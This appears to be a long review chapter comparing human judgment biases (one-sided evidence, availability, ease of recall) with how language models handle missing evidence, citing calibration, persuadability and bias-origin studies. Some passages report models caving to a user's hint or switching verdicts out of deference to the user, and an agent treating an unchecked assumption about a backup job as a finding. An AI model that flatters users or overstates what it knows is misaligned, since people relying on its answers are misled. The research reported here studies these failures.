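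These participants did not show undiscounted confidence as defined earlier, because they did not know that anything was missing. Someone who has read three good reasons to merge and none against, with no hint of a second set of reasons, has reasonable grounds for confidence. The two studies found a similar result, but only in the jury study did people know that information was missing and still fail to allow for it.

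### Coherence as a source of confidence

Kahneman's link between confidence and coherence would explain both results. Arguments from one side all support the same conclusion, and adding the other side's arguments introduces conflict, which makes people less sure.

Brenner and colleagues say that earlier research fits this account. They cite experiments by Peterson and Pitz in which people predicted how many games a baseball team would win. People generally gave wider ranges when a new fact conflicted with an earlier one, for instance when a team with good pitching turned out to hit poorly. Brenner and colleagues also discuss a 1965 study by Oskamp, in which people grew more confident as they read more of a case, although their accuracy hardly changed. In that study, the new material generally agreed with the old. So more information can raise or lower confidence, depending on whether it agrees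 with the information a person already has.

Agreement is often a good reason for confidence, but it is a mistake to treat a lawyer's three arguments like the reports of three independent witnesses. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each witness reports something twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. But if a competent lawyer is equally likely to find three respectable arguments whether or not the client deserves to win, finding them leaves the odds even.

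An agent can make the same mistake without anyone trying to persuade it. Old files, a folder name that ends in "old" and a note that the project is finished are all consistent with one another, but none of them is evidence about whether a backup job reads the folder.

In other settings, people are too cautious about missing information. Brenner and colleagues cite several studies, including one on choosing between job candidates, which suggest that people rate an option lower when one of its attributes is missing, as if the missing value were below average. This is default fill-in with a pessimistic default. Brenner and colleagues see it as consistent with their own results, since people give the missing information too little credit in both cases. But the effect on a decision can be the opposite, because people become wary of the option they know less about.

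The difference may depend on how visible the gap is. A table of candidates has an empty cell where a reference is missing, but nothing in a lawyer's argument marks where the reply would go. The participants who predicted jury decisions were repeatedly reminded that a reply existed, so a general warning does not seem to have the same effect as an empty cell. If that is right, a tool result with the line "programs that read this folder: unknown" should make an agent more careful than one that leaves the line out, although none of these studies tested that.

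### Language models with part of the evidence

The most direct test of language models is in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026), which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right when it is given different parts of the evidence for the same question. Some questions required three facts in a chain, each from a different Wikipedia paragraph, so the model needed one answer before it could look for the next. Li and colleagues replaced any missing paragraphs with irrelevant ones, so that the number of paragraphs did not reveal how many useful ones were missing.

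The model answered ten times for each set of paragraphs, and its success rate was the share of correct answers. In a separate prompt, the model had to choose between answering now and seeking more information. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to answering now.

When the model had the first two facts but not the last, its confidence was 0.71 and its success rate was 0.06. Each useful paragraph raised its confidence, but it almost never succeeded without the last one. Its confidence was similar with any two of the three, even though it did well only when the last was among them. This is closer to Oskamp's result than to the jury experiment, since the paragraphs agreed with one another and confidence rose with their number.

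A medical example shows the same error. A two-day-old boy is vomiting and has a swollen abdomen, and the correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Given only the boy's history, a model with 9 billion parameters had a confidence of 0.96 but was right in only 2 of 10 attempts. An X-ray showing a blockage raised its confidence to 0.99 and its success to 4 in 10. When the model also had the biopsy result, the only evidence that settles the diagnosis, it was right every time. Its confidence was already close to 1 before the biopsy, so the changes in confidence gave almost no indication of which test mattered.

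The models were somewhat sensitive to missing evidence. Across four models and three sets of questions, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was between 0.25 and 0.45. It was usually weaker when the models were asked to state a probability in words. Li and colleagues then trained the models to match their confidence to their measured success rates on many partial sets of evidence. In the two-fact case, confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.16. Training only on questions with complete evidence worked less well, which suggests that a model needs practice with incomplete evidence to learn what it can answer from such evidence. All the evidence sets were prepared in advance, so the results don't show how the trained models would behave as agents that gather evidence themselves.

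Results also depend on how confidence is measured. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, answer questions about a passage ten times each as he shortened the passage. He measured confidence as the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one. On the questions that depended most on the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 without it, but this share was still 0.52. He chose these questions partly because accuracy dropped sharply without the passage, which partly explains the low accuracy. Agreement of 0.52 also doesn't mean that the model claimed a 52 per cent chance of being right.

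Entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different possibilities, rose steadily as the passage got shorter, and it predicted accuracy better. Variation across repeated answers can therefore indicate that information is missing, but not when the model keeps giving the same default answer. When asked what "AFC" stands for without the passage, which was about American football, the model almost always answered "Asian Football Confederation". About 10 per cent of the 400 questions produced a consistent wrong answer like this, which repeating the question would not expose.

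Rising confidence is sometimes justified. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), incomplete evidence slightly raised models' confidence on every measure, but that evidence was a true part of the full answer and worked as a hint. Rising confidence is a mistake when it rises by more than accuracy does, as it did with the three-fact questions.

### Language models given one side of a dispute

A brief search found no study that repeats the jury experiment with language models by giving them one side's arguments and asking for a probability or a predicted vote. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) comes closest, but it recorded verdicts. The study used 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed. A model first decided each case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received the same material with an argument for only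 the side it had ruled against.

The large closed models (versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT) changed their verdict in 7 to 19 per cent of trials, and the other models did so in 29 to 93 per cent. Some of these changes are noise, because models sometimes decide the same case differently when they see it again. The Gemini setting that changed its verdict in 7 per cent of trials also departed from its usual verdict about 8 per cent of the time when it saw no arguments, so one side's argument had little detectable effect on it. One-sided arguments decided most cases for models like Qwen3-32B. A changed verdict is not necessarily wrong in a case that divided the judges. The design also cannot detect when a model keeps its verdict but becomes much more or much less sure of it.

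Deference to the user can look like neglect of the missing side. When Suttle and Lillis showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 its earlier verdict and presented the opposing argument as the user's reply, it switched in 55 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 11 to 18 per cent when it saw the argument alone, although the missing side was absent in both cases. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in seven older open models. The models read one person's account of a quarrel, posted on a web forum, and predicted whether the forum's readers would blame that person. They favoured the person more when they talked with that person than when they only read the same evidence. However, the forum's readers had also seen only one account, so the models could predict correctly without allowing for the other party.

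Cautious wording is poor evidence that a model has considered more than one interpretation. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 responses by Claude, GPT and Gemini models to ambiguous social situations. In 63 of them, the model used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but still built its answer around a single interpretation.

A proper test could use the 1,200 arguments that Suttle and Lillis generated for the two sides of their cases. A researcher could give a model one side's argument and ask it to predict, with a 90 per cent range, how many of 20 judge models would find for that party after reading both sides. The argument should be presented as a document rather than as the user's opinion, so that deference to the user doesn't affect the result. Half the trials could add the question about the strength of the missing side, which would show whether the simplest remedy for people also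 works on models.

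## Availability in human judgment and in language models

The people who predicted jury votes had never read some of the arguments. Availability can also distort the judgment of someone who has all the relevant information, because some of it is easier to recall than the rest. Psychologists have often studied this with letters and words, since every adult reader has seen millions of them and researchers can count how common each one is.

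### The letter K

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to judge whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words, and to estimate the ratio of the two frequencies. They told participants that the count excluded words of fewer than three letters.

All five letters are more common in third place than in first. A typical text contains about twice as many words with K in third place as words that begin with K. Yet 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters, and only 47 chose third place for most. The median estimate for every letter was 2 to 1 in favour of first place, the reverse of the true ratio for K. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, and people still favoured first place when each judged only one letter.

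Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people answer by trying to think of words of both kinds. Words like "king" come to mind quickly, but it is hard to find words like "make" by their third letter. People can judge by how easily the words come to mind, without finishing the search. In another of the studies, participants had seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of other categories they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually named.

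The letter study didn't measure how easily its participants could recall either kind of word, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

### Ease of recall or number of examples

Someone who finds it easy to think of words that begin with K will usually also think of more of them, so the judgment that such words are common could come from the feeling of ease or from the longer list. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, found the same ambiguity in another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. People who heard the names of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women said that the list contained more men. But they also recalled about 50 per cent more of the famous names than of the others, so they may have judged by how many names of each sex they remembered.

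Schwarz and colleagues separated the number of examples people recall from how easily they recall them by making the longer list harder to produce. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 times they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 times they had behaved unassertively. Most people could easily think of eight or nine examples but struggled to think of more than ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale.

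Students who recalled twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated their assertiveness at 5.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who recalled only six. If they had judged from the examples alone, the students with twelve should have considered themselves the most assertive. Recalling unassertive behaviour had the reverse effect, with average ratings of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. The students seem to have reasoned that if examples were so hard to recall, the behaviour could not be typical of them.

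This interaction fell just short of statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students reproduced it more clearly. The second experiment also tested another explanation, that people who need 12 examples include weak ones. Two raters judged the last two examples from a sample of participants and found those from the longer lists no weaker. In a third experiment, the effect disappeared when participants had reason to attribute the ease or difficulty to something else.

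*The availability heuristic revisited* (1995) applied the same idea to estimates of frequency. Its 28 undergraduates gave the lowest estimates when they believed an irrelevant feature of the setting had helped their recall, and the highest when they believed it had hindered their recall. People appear to treat ease of recall as evidence unless they think something else caused it. The samples were small, but this result is hard to explain by the number of examples alone.

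### The challenge to the letter study

The five letters in the original study were not typical. In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) repeat Lopes and Oden's objection that 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third. Someone who knew this but knew nothing about K in particular could sensibly answer "first". Sedlmeier and colleagues also found only one published replication of the study, in a one-page article.

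They tested several explanations in German with a wider range of letters, comparing the first position in a word with the second. To measure directly how easily words come to mind, they gave 131 students ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in a given position, and timed how long another 20 students took to think of one such word. The table shows what each explanation predicts for R, which comes first in about 20 per cent of the German words that have it in first or second position.

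| What people base their estimate on | Predicted estimate for R in first place |
|---|---|
| How many words they can recall | About 60% |
| Whether the letter is a vowel or a consonant | 56.5% |
| The letter's own frequency, pulled towards 50% | About 41% |

The last explanation assumes that readers keep track of individual letters, but overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones. From an older study of letter frequencies, Sedlmeier and colleagues took the size of this error to be 70 per cent of the distance from the middle:

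estimate = actual share − 0.7 × (actual share − 50)

This explanation fitted the results best. In one study, 114 students judged eight letters each, and in another, 390 students judged only one each. The second study included four consonants that are more common in second place, and the typical estimate put none of them above 50 per cent. In a third study, 77 students produced words for four letters before making any estimates, but their estimates still did not follow recall.

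Tversky and Kahneman were right that words are easier to recall by their first letter. On average, about 60 per cent of the words the German speakers produced began with the letter, and the timings also supported this. But ease of recall did not determine the speakers' judgments about letters.

The alternative does not explain the original result either, because pulling an estimate towards 50 per cent cannot move it past 50 per cent. If K comes first in a third of the relevant English words, the formula gives an estimate of 45 per cent, which still puts third place ahead. The original participants' median estimate was 67 per cent. The German studies changed both the language and the letter position, so they show that the effect is not general but leave its cause in the 1973 study open.

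Other findings from 1973 don't depend on a choice of letters. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 people how many different committees of a given size a group of ten could form. The group can form 45 committees of two and also 45 of eight, because choosing two members leaves a committee of eight. But the median estimates fell as the committees grew. Small committees are easier to picture, since a group of ten splits into five separate pairs. People certainly made an error here, but the study again didn't measure how easily they pictured the committees.

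Recall also remains a plausible explanation for some judgments about everyday risks. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005), people judged which of two risks kills more people each year. An explanation based on recall and one based on frequencies pulled towards the average predicted their choices almost equally well, and both did better than the other two explanations. The evidence for availability is therefore strongest where researchers have varied how easily examples come to mind, as Schwarz and colleagues did, and weaker where they have inferred availability from a wrong answer.

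### What could take the place of ease in a model

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). This takes about the same amount of computation whether the likeliest token is common or rare. Two quantities could take the place of ease of recall: how often something occurs in the training text, and how probable the model makes it as the next token.

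How common a word is in text can differ widely from how probable it is in a particular context. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, use the example of Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo. Paris is by far the most common in text, but Antananarivo is more relevant to a question about African capitals. A model trained on such text can give Antananarivo a high probability after that question, even though the name is rare overall.

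Frequency in text can also differ from frequency in the world. Zotos and colleagues cite a count of digitised books in which "green banana" appeared more than four times as often as "yellow banana", presumably because writers seldom mention the usual colour. A model could make this kind of availability error without anything like a feeling that some examples are easier to recall.

Another difference is that a person can notice that recall was difficult, treat this as evidence, and ignore it after learning that a noisy room was to blame. A model does not normally weigh a token's probability as evidence before answering, because that probability determines which answer it gives. Telling the model about a noisy room only adds a sentence to its context.

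To test whether this difference matters in practice, a researcher could adapt the experiment with 6 and 12 examples by having a model list either 6 or 12 incidents of some kind and then estimate how common they are. If only the content of the list affects the model, the longer list should raise its estimate or leave it unchanged. A lower estimate after 12 incidents would resemble the human result and would need another explanation. None of the model studies below ran this test.

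### Vivid stories in the prompt

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the model studies, covering 45 models. The team worked with psychologists on 220 scenario templates for eight biases, then used a program to fill in the details, making 5,500 versions. In their example for availability, a traveller remembers a friend's story about a turbulent flight that ended in an emergency landing, and asks whether flying or driving is safer. "Driving" counts as the biased answer.

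Averaged over all eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 per cent for the best model to 57.3 per cent for the worst. For availability alone, the range was wider, from 1.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 50.7 per cent for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The availability average over all models and prompts was about 17 per cent, and only confirmation bias had a lower average.

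Model size made a large difference. The paper's summary of this effect is hard to use because it gives 39.5 per cent as a share of cases in one place and as the largest reduction in another. The effect is clearer in the Qwen2.5 family, which comes in seven sizes.

| Parameters (billions) | Biased answers to availability questions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% |
| 1.5 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% |
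| 14 | 7.1% |
| 32 | 4.8% |
| 72 | 2.0% |

The smallest model may do better than the next smallest only because of the scoring. Knipper and colleagues sorted answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated, and counted only the biased ones against a model. A model that misunderstands the question and gives an unrelated answer therefore appears less biased.

More detailed prompts also reduced the bias. With the barest prompts, 27.8 per cent of availability answers were biased. This fell to 17.9 per cent when the prompt added some context and restated the task, and to 12.9 per cent when it also broke the task into steps and described a good answer. Adding true background information did not reduce it further (13.4 per cent). The models may already have had the facts they needed, in which case the instructions mainly affected whether they used them.

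*A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, a summary of experiments on two models from 2023, reports more availability bias in the more capable model, by contrast. GPT-4 gave biased answers in 93.2 per cent of availability trials, and GPT-3.5 in 19 per cent. The researchers tested each bias with a single study, which they repeated 1,000 times in each condition. The percentages therefore show how consistently each model answered one kind of question, not how many different questions would mislead it. Knipper and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of model size because they used 30 scenario templates and 45 models, though the newest of those models date from early 2025.

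The flight question tests only part of what availability could mean for a model. The story about the emergency landing is in the prompt, so a biased answer shows that the model gave too much weight to its context. Training text probably repeats the correct answer, that flying is safer than driving, very often, so a model could choose it because it is familiar, without comparing any risks. A model with a low bias score could therefore still make serious errors about hazards that people write about too much or too little. Testing for those errors would require questions that contain no story, about pairs of risks where the one that kills fewer people gets more coverage and no well-known saying corrects the impression.

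### When frequency in text is a useful cue

Zotos and colleagues measured how often the answer option most prevalent in text is the correct one. They used multiple-choice questions from university courses in biopsychology and immunopharmacology and from a public set of science questions. For each question, they combined the answer options, without the question itself, and retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning. They then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled and treated the option with the most passages as the most prevalent.

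Always choosing that option would beat random guessing on every set, by 0.9 percentage points on three-option biopsychology questions, 5.9 on four-option biopsychology questions, 2.4 on immunopharmacology and 9.0 on general science, where it would score 34 per cent against a chance level of 25. So frequency in text carries some information about which answer is right, even for someone who hasn't read the question.

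Including the question in the search raises accuracy much further. When Zotos and colleagues did this, the most prevalent option was correct for 68.7 per cent of the general science questions. A common answer is therefore a reasonable guess when no other information is available, but its prevalence is a poor reason to ignore the question.

How well the cue works also depends on who wrote the wrong answers. When the new wrong options for the science questions came from two of the five language models used, choosing the most prevalent option scored about 20 per cent, which is worse than chance. With wrong options from three Qwen models, it scored about 38 or 39 per cent. The correct answers were the same throughout. A test-taker cannot tell from the options alone which of these situations applies.

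Prevalence in Wikipedia was a poor measure of what people find familiar. In an online experiment, 106 participants saw only the answer options and chose the term they thought most people would recognise. They tended to choose less prevalent terms on the three-option biopsychology questions, and the relation was mostly weak on the other question sets. Wikipedia prevalence without the question also did not predict how many students had answered correctly. Predictions of human availability errors based on text frequency may therefore be wrong.

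Zotos and colleagues show that a model could gain a few points on such tests by preferring common answers, which makes this preference harder to classify as an error. They scored a simple rule, though, so their results don't show that language models follow it.

### Is it a bias to prefer the common answer?

Lin and Ng (2023) made an early claim of availability bias in a language model. They studied BERT, a small model from 2018, on relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence and labels the relation between two things it mentions, such as whether one drug interacts with another. BERT's errors favoured labels that were common in its training examples, and Lin and Ng compared this to availability bias in people.

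The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that this behaviour is defensible. Suppose that 80 of every 100 training sentences report no interaction between the drugs. If a new sentence gives no useful information, a model that answers "no interaction" will be right 80 per cent of the time, while one that treats both labels as equally likely will be right half the time. Kahneman used his question about Steve to fault people for ignoring base rates like this one, so it would be odd to fault a model for using them.

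The defence does not cover a model that answers "no interaction" when the sentence contains strong evidence of one. As in the example of the three witnesses, the evidence multiplies the starting odds. The odds of an interaction start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the wording is ten times as likely in a sentence that reports an interaction as in one that does not, the odds rise to 2.5, a probability of 71 per cent. A model that still answers "no interaction" is giving the common label more weight than its training data justify.

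The 80 per cent comes from the training data and may not hold where the model is used. Suppose the wording is only three times as likely when there is an interaction as when there isn't. Starting from the training odds of 0.25, the probability of an interaction is 43 per cent, so "no interaction" is the better answer. But if half the sentences in the hospital that uses the model report interactions, the same wording should raise the probability to 75 per cent, and a model that keeps its training odds will make avoidable errors. Even a correct probability doesn't settle what to do, since missing an interaction between two drugs may do far more harm than checking a harmless pair.

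Thorstad's defence therefore holds if the only evidence of bias is that a model prefers common labels. A particular model is biased if its probabilities don't match the outcomes where people use it. A researcher could test this by collecting the sentences to which the model assigns an 80 per cent chance of "no interaction" and counting how many report none.

The letter study shows why such a check is necessary. Lopes and Oden's defence of the participants has the same structure as Thorstad's, because it assumes that people who know nothing about K rely on what is common among consonants. That strategy is sensible, but the German participants did not follow it, and they knew more about individual letters than Lopes and Oden assumed.

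The starting probability of 20 per cent in the folder example needs the same kind of check. It is sound if it comes from data on similar servers, but not if it reflects how often people write about them. Even a sound figure doesn't justify filling in the missing fact by default, because an agent that writes in its plan that no job uses the folder may later read its own note as a finding.

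## Whether models take these biases from human text

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, so they might pick up human biases from it. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) considered this likely and measured 30 biases in 20 models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Most average scores were in the same direction as the human bias. But the models tended to favour change, while people tend to favour the status quo, and copying people would not by itself explain this difference.

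If a model shows the same bias as people, that is only weak evidence that it took the bias from human text. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a person and a model can reach the same answer by different processes. To trace a bias to human text, researchers have to track how it develops during training.

### What would show inheritance

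Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to be an assistant, usually starting with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and answers. They often add stages that reward answers that people prefer or that automatic checks score highly.

An agent may overlook unlisted backup jobs because people who write about clearing out servers overlook them too. If so, the base model should already make this mistake when researchers test it in a format it can handle. The mistake should persist when developers fine-tune the same base model on different instruction data. It should become rarer if the pretraining text changes, for instance to records by administrators who always note which jobs they checked.

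Changing the training text is the most informative test and the most expensive. A bias that persists through later training could come from the text the base model was trained on, or from the model's size, architecture or training method.

### Swapping the instruction data

Early evidence seemed to point to instruction tuning as the source of these biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for the decoy effect (an inferior extra option changes the choice between the other two), the certainty effect (preferring a sure outcome to an uncertain one of higher value) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable). It found more bias in instruction-tuned models such as Flan-T5 and GPT-4. But comparing models before and after tuning cannot show whether tuning created a bias or brought out a tendency the base model already had.

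*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests whether biases come from the base model or the instruction data. The experiment uses two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single question-and-answer format. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan, so Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on both. OLMo and T5 should show similar biases after training on the same dataset if the biases come from the instruction data, but each should keep its own pattern across both datasets if they come from the base model.

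Tuning also involves chance, because a random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of some parameters. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated each combination with three seeds, making 12 tuned models. Some scores varied greatly between seeds; for status-quo bias, OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Averages over the three seeds were more stable, and correlated at 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the developers' own tuned versions.

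The experiment covered 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues, with 1,000 test cases for each of the 30. Each case has a neutral version and a version with something added to trigger the bias. In its usual form, the score is

*k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂)

where *a*₁ is the answer to the neutral version and *a*₂ the answer to the other. The factor *k* is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the human direction positive. One case tests anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number. The neutral version asks what share of a resource to allocate, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. If the answer rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the score is 20/70, or about 0.29.

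Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between models. The table also gives the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models are much closer to their own group than to the other group.

| How the models are grouped | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
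| By base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models with the same base were about 11 per cent closer to each other than models with different bases. Models tuned on the same instruction data were about 4 per cent closer than models tuned on different data. The base model therefore mattered more, but the groups overlapped heavily (silhouette score 0.104). Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments is stronger than these distances justify.

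Some individual biases varied more clearly with the base model. Belief-bias scores on logically valid arguments were negative for all six versions of OLMo (−0.06 to −0.31) and positive for all six versions of T5 (0.06 to 0.11).

Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that other groups had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. This is modest support, because there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so the split by base model had a one in ten chance of fitting the results best by chance alone.

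The experiment shows that some biases persist when later training differs, but not that they come from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different collections of text, but judged it too costly.

The base models also didn't clearly show the biases before tuning. Their belief-bias scores on valid arguments were 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves a latent bias that tuning brings out. But the base models scored 28.6 and 23.0 per cent on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing gives 25 per cent. A model that is close to guessing will show no bias whether or not it has learned one, so the low bias scores aren't evidence for or against inheritance.

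### A test with a missing figure

One of the 32 biases, survivorship bias, directly concerns missing information. It is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed some selection while ignoring those that did not. In Malberg and colleagues' test, a manager has to pick good candidates from a pool that also contains bad ones. The neutral version gives the shares of good and bad candidates who have some characteristic. Both shares lie between 90 and 95 per cent, so the characteristic hardly separates the two groups. The other version gives only the share for the good candidates. In both versions, the model rates how important the characteristic is for telling good candidates from bad ones.

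Itzhak and colleagues found almost no effect. The average scores for the four combinations of base model and instruction data were between 0.00 and 0.05, below their noise threshold of 0.088. Their evidence that biases follow the base model therefore doesn't extend to this bias.

Malberg and colleagues had found a much larger effect, averaging 0.41 over their 20 models. A rating that rises from 3 to 5 on the seven-point scale gives about this score. In the Llama family, larger models generally scored higher: 0.12 at 1 billion parameters, 0.07 at 3 billion, 0.39 at 8 billion, 0.73 at 70 billion and 0.82 at 405 billion. The models in the swap may therefore have been too weak to show the effect.

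A positive score is not always a mistake, though. The two figures together show that the characteristic is nearly useless, but someone who sees only one can reasonably rate it higher. The test doesn't show how much higher. Adding the line "share among bad candidates: unknown" would help, because a model that had already allowed for the missing figure should barely change its rating.

Malberg and colleagues also measured information bias, a nearly opposite tendency to ask for more information when none of it could change the decision. It had the highest average of all 30 biases, at 0.54. GPT-4o scored high on both information bias (0.65) and survivorship bias (0.79). A model may therefore ask for more information when prompted to, but still give too much weight to half a comparison when nothing mentions the other half.

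The availability test added a recent example of an outcome to the prompt. In the swap, only OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 had an average above the noise threshold (0.19), so this bias seems to have required a particular combination of base model and instruction data.

### What later training adds

The format of a test can hide a bias that a base model already has. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied "caving", in which a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt contains a hint toward a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B". In the chat format that assistants use, four of six base models rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so they had few correct answers to give up. In plain text, base models caved often. Later training seemed to increase caving in four models when they were tested in the chat format, but in three of them the increase disappeared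 or reversed in plain text.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow such hints. The format problem may also explain this result.

Gupta and colleagues then tuned a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. In the chat format, the tuned model followed hints at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. A final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. Pretraining apparently supplied the mechanism, while later training affected when it operated and how strongly.

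Other tendencies grow mainly after pretraining. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and looked for answers that a model kept repeating. In one model, Olmo-3-7B, repeated answers that survived a change of scenario rose only from 9.8 per cent of prompts at pretraining to 12.6 per cent at the end of later training. Repeated answers that depended on the original wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent over the same period.

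Some biases seem to start in later training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options stayed flat through instruction tuning, then jumped when the model learned from pairs of better and worse chat responses. A related model trained on pairs that ranked reasoning instead of chat behaviour didn't develop the preference. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) also attributes geopolitical bias to later training.

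Later training can also weaken a bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. The origin of one bias is therefore weak evidence about the origin of another. None of these studies of later training tested how models handle missing facts.

### Rival explanations

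Later training may reward complete, confident answers. People who rate answers might prefer a plan for clearing the folder to a list of things the agent cannot see. If this is the cause, a base model tested in a suitable format should allow for missing facts better than the finished assistant does, and the error should grow at the training stages that use rewards. Rewarding models for admitting that they lack evidence should reduce the error. Li and colleagues lowered unjustified confidence by training models on incomplete evidence, but this doesn't show that rewards caused the problem, because such training could work whatever the cause.

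Next-token prediction could also produce the error, whatever text a model learns from. Documents mostly keep discussing things they have already mentioned. After a list of three old files, a sentence about those files is more likely than one about a backup job. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and describe text generation as a walk from one token to the next, with no step that checks the result against the world. In their comparison, models have "forced confidence" where people have a sense of their own uncertainty. If next-token prediction is the cause, a model trained on machine logs should make the same error as one trained on human writing.

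Li and colleagues' models adjusted somewhat to missing evidence even before the extra training, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of this view.

The table compares these two explanations with inheritance.

| Proposed cause | Base model | Different pretraining text | Different later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in human text | Makes the error | Error changes | Error mostly persists |
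| Reward for confident answers | Makes it less or not at all | Little change | Error changes |
| Next-token prediction | Makes the error | Error persists | Error mostly persists |

The swap experiment therefore cannot separate errors in human text from next-token prediction, because both predict that the error stays with the base model.

Some apparent errors may be reasonable responses to limited information, as Thorstad argued about the preference for common labels. But a reasonable model should still change its estimate when it is told how its information was selected. If a model has read 90 forum posts describing uneventful clean-ups, and is then told that moderators delete posts about failures, it should become much less confident that clean-ups are safe.

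Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, expect models to fail at this. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler introduced the term "metacognitive myopia" for people's tendency to use even large amounts of data fairly accurately while neglecting where the data came from and whether they are valid. Scholten and colleagues argue that models do the same. In the forum example, a model with this problem would count the 90 posts correctly but ignore most of what it learned about the moderators.

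Their framework lists five symptoms:

- using information from invalid sources
- giving extra weight to repeated information
- neglecting base rates
- deciding by how often something appears
- drawing wrong conclusions from grouped data, for instance by applying a pattern among groups to individuals

Scholten and colleagues regard the last two as predictions that still need testing.

They also criticize the idea that models simply copy biased language. They argue that it adds little to the observation that biased input produces biased output, and that it doesn't explain which biases appear or why some seem specific to models. They attribute the source of a bias to the sample and its persistence to a lack of monitoring and control. This fits the survivorship test, where half of the comparison is missing because of how the evidence reached the model. But the paper is theoretical, and its claim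 that neural networks lack monitoring altogether is too strong if their confidence partly tracks missing evidence.

### An illusion that people and models share

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) examines an error that models are unlikely to have read about. The test picture shows a short sloping line inside a circle, with a column of 11 dots to the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Of 131 people, 6 chose that dot, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots from the top. Five models that accept images chose the top dot in 2 of 299 trials. On a scale where 0 is correct and 10 is the largest possible error, people averaged 4.15 and the models between 4.91 and 7.78.

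One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, contained more accurate information than its answers suggested. The researchers could recover the correct dot from the output of the part that processes images with an average error of 0.71 dots, compared with 4.22 for the model's answers, counted from the top. They also read out the most likely answer at successive layers of the part that produces language. The correct answer, "1", ranked first in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with "5".

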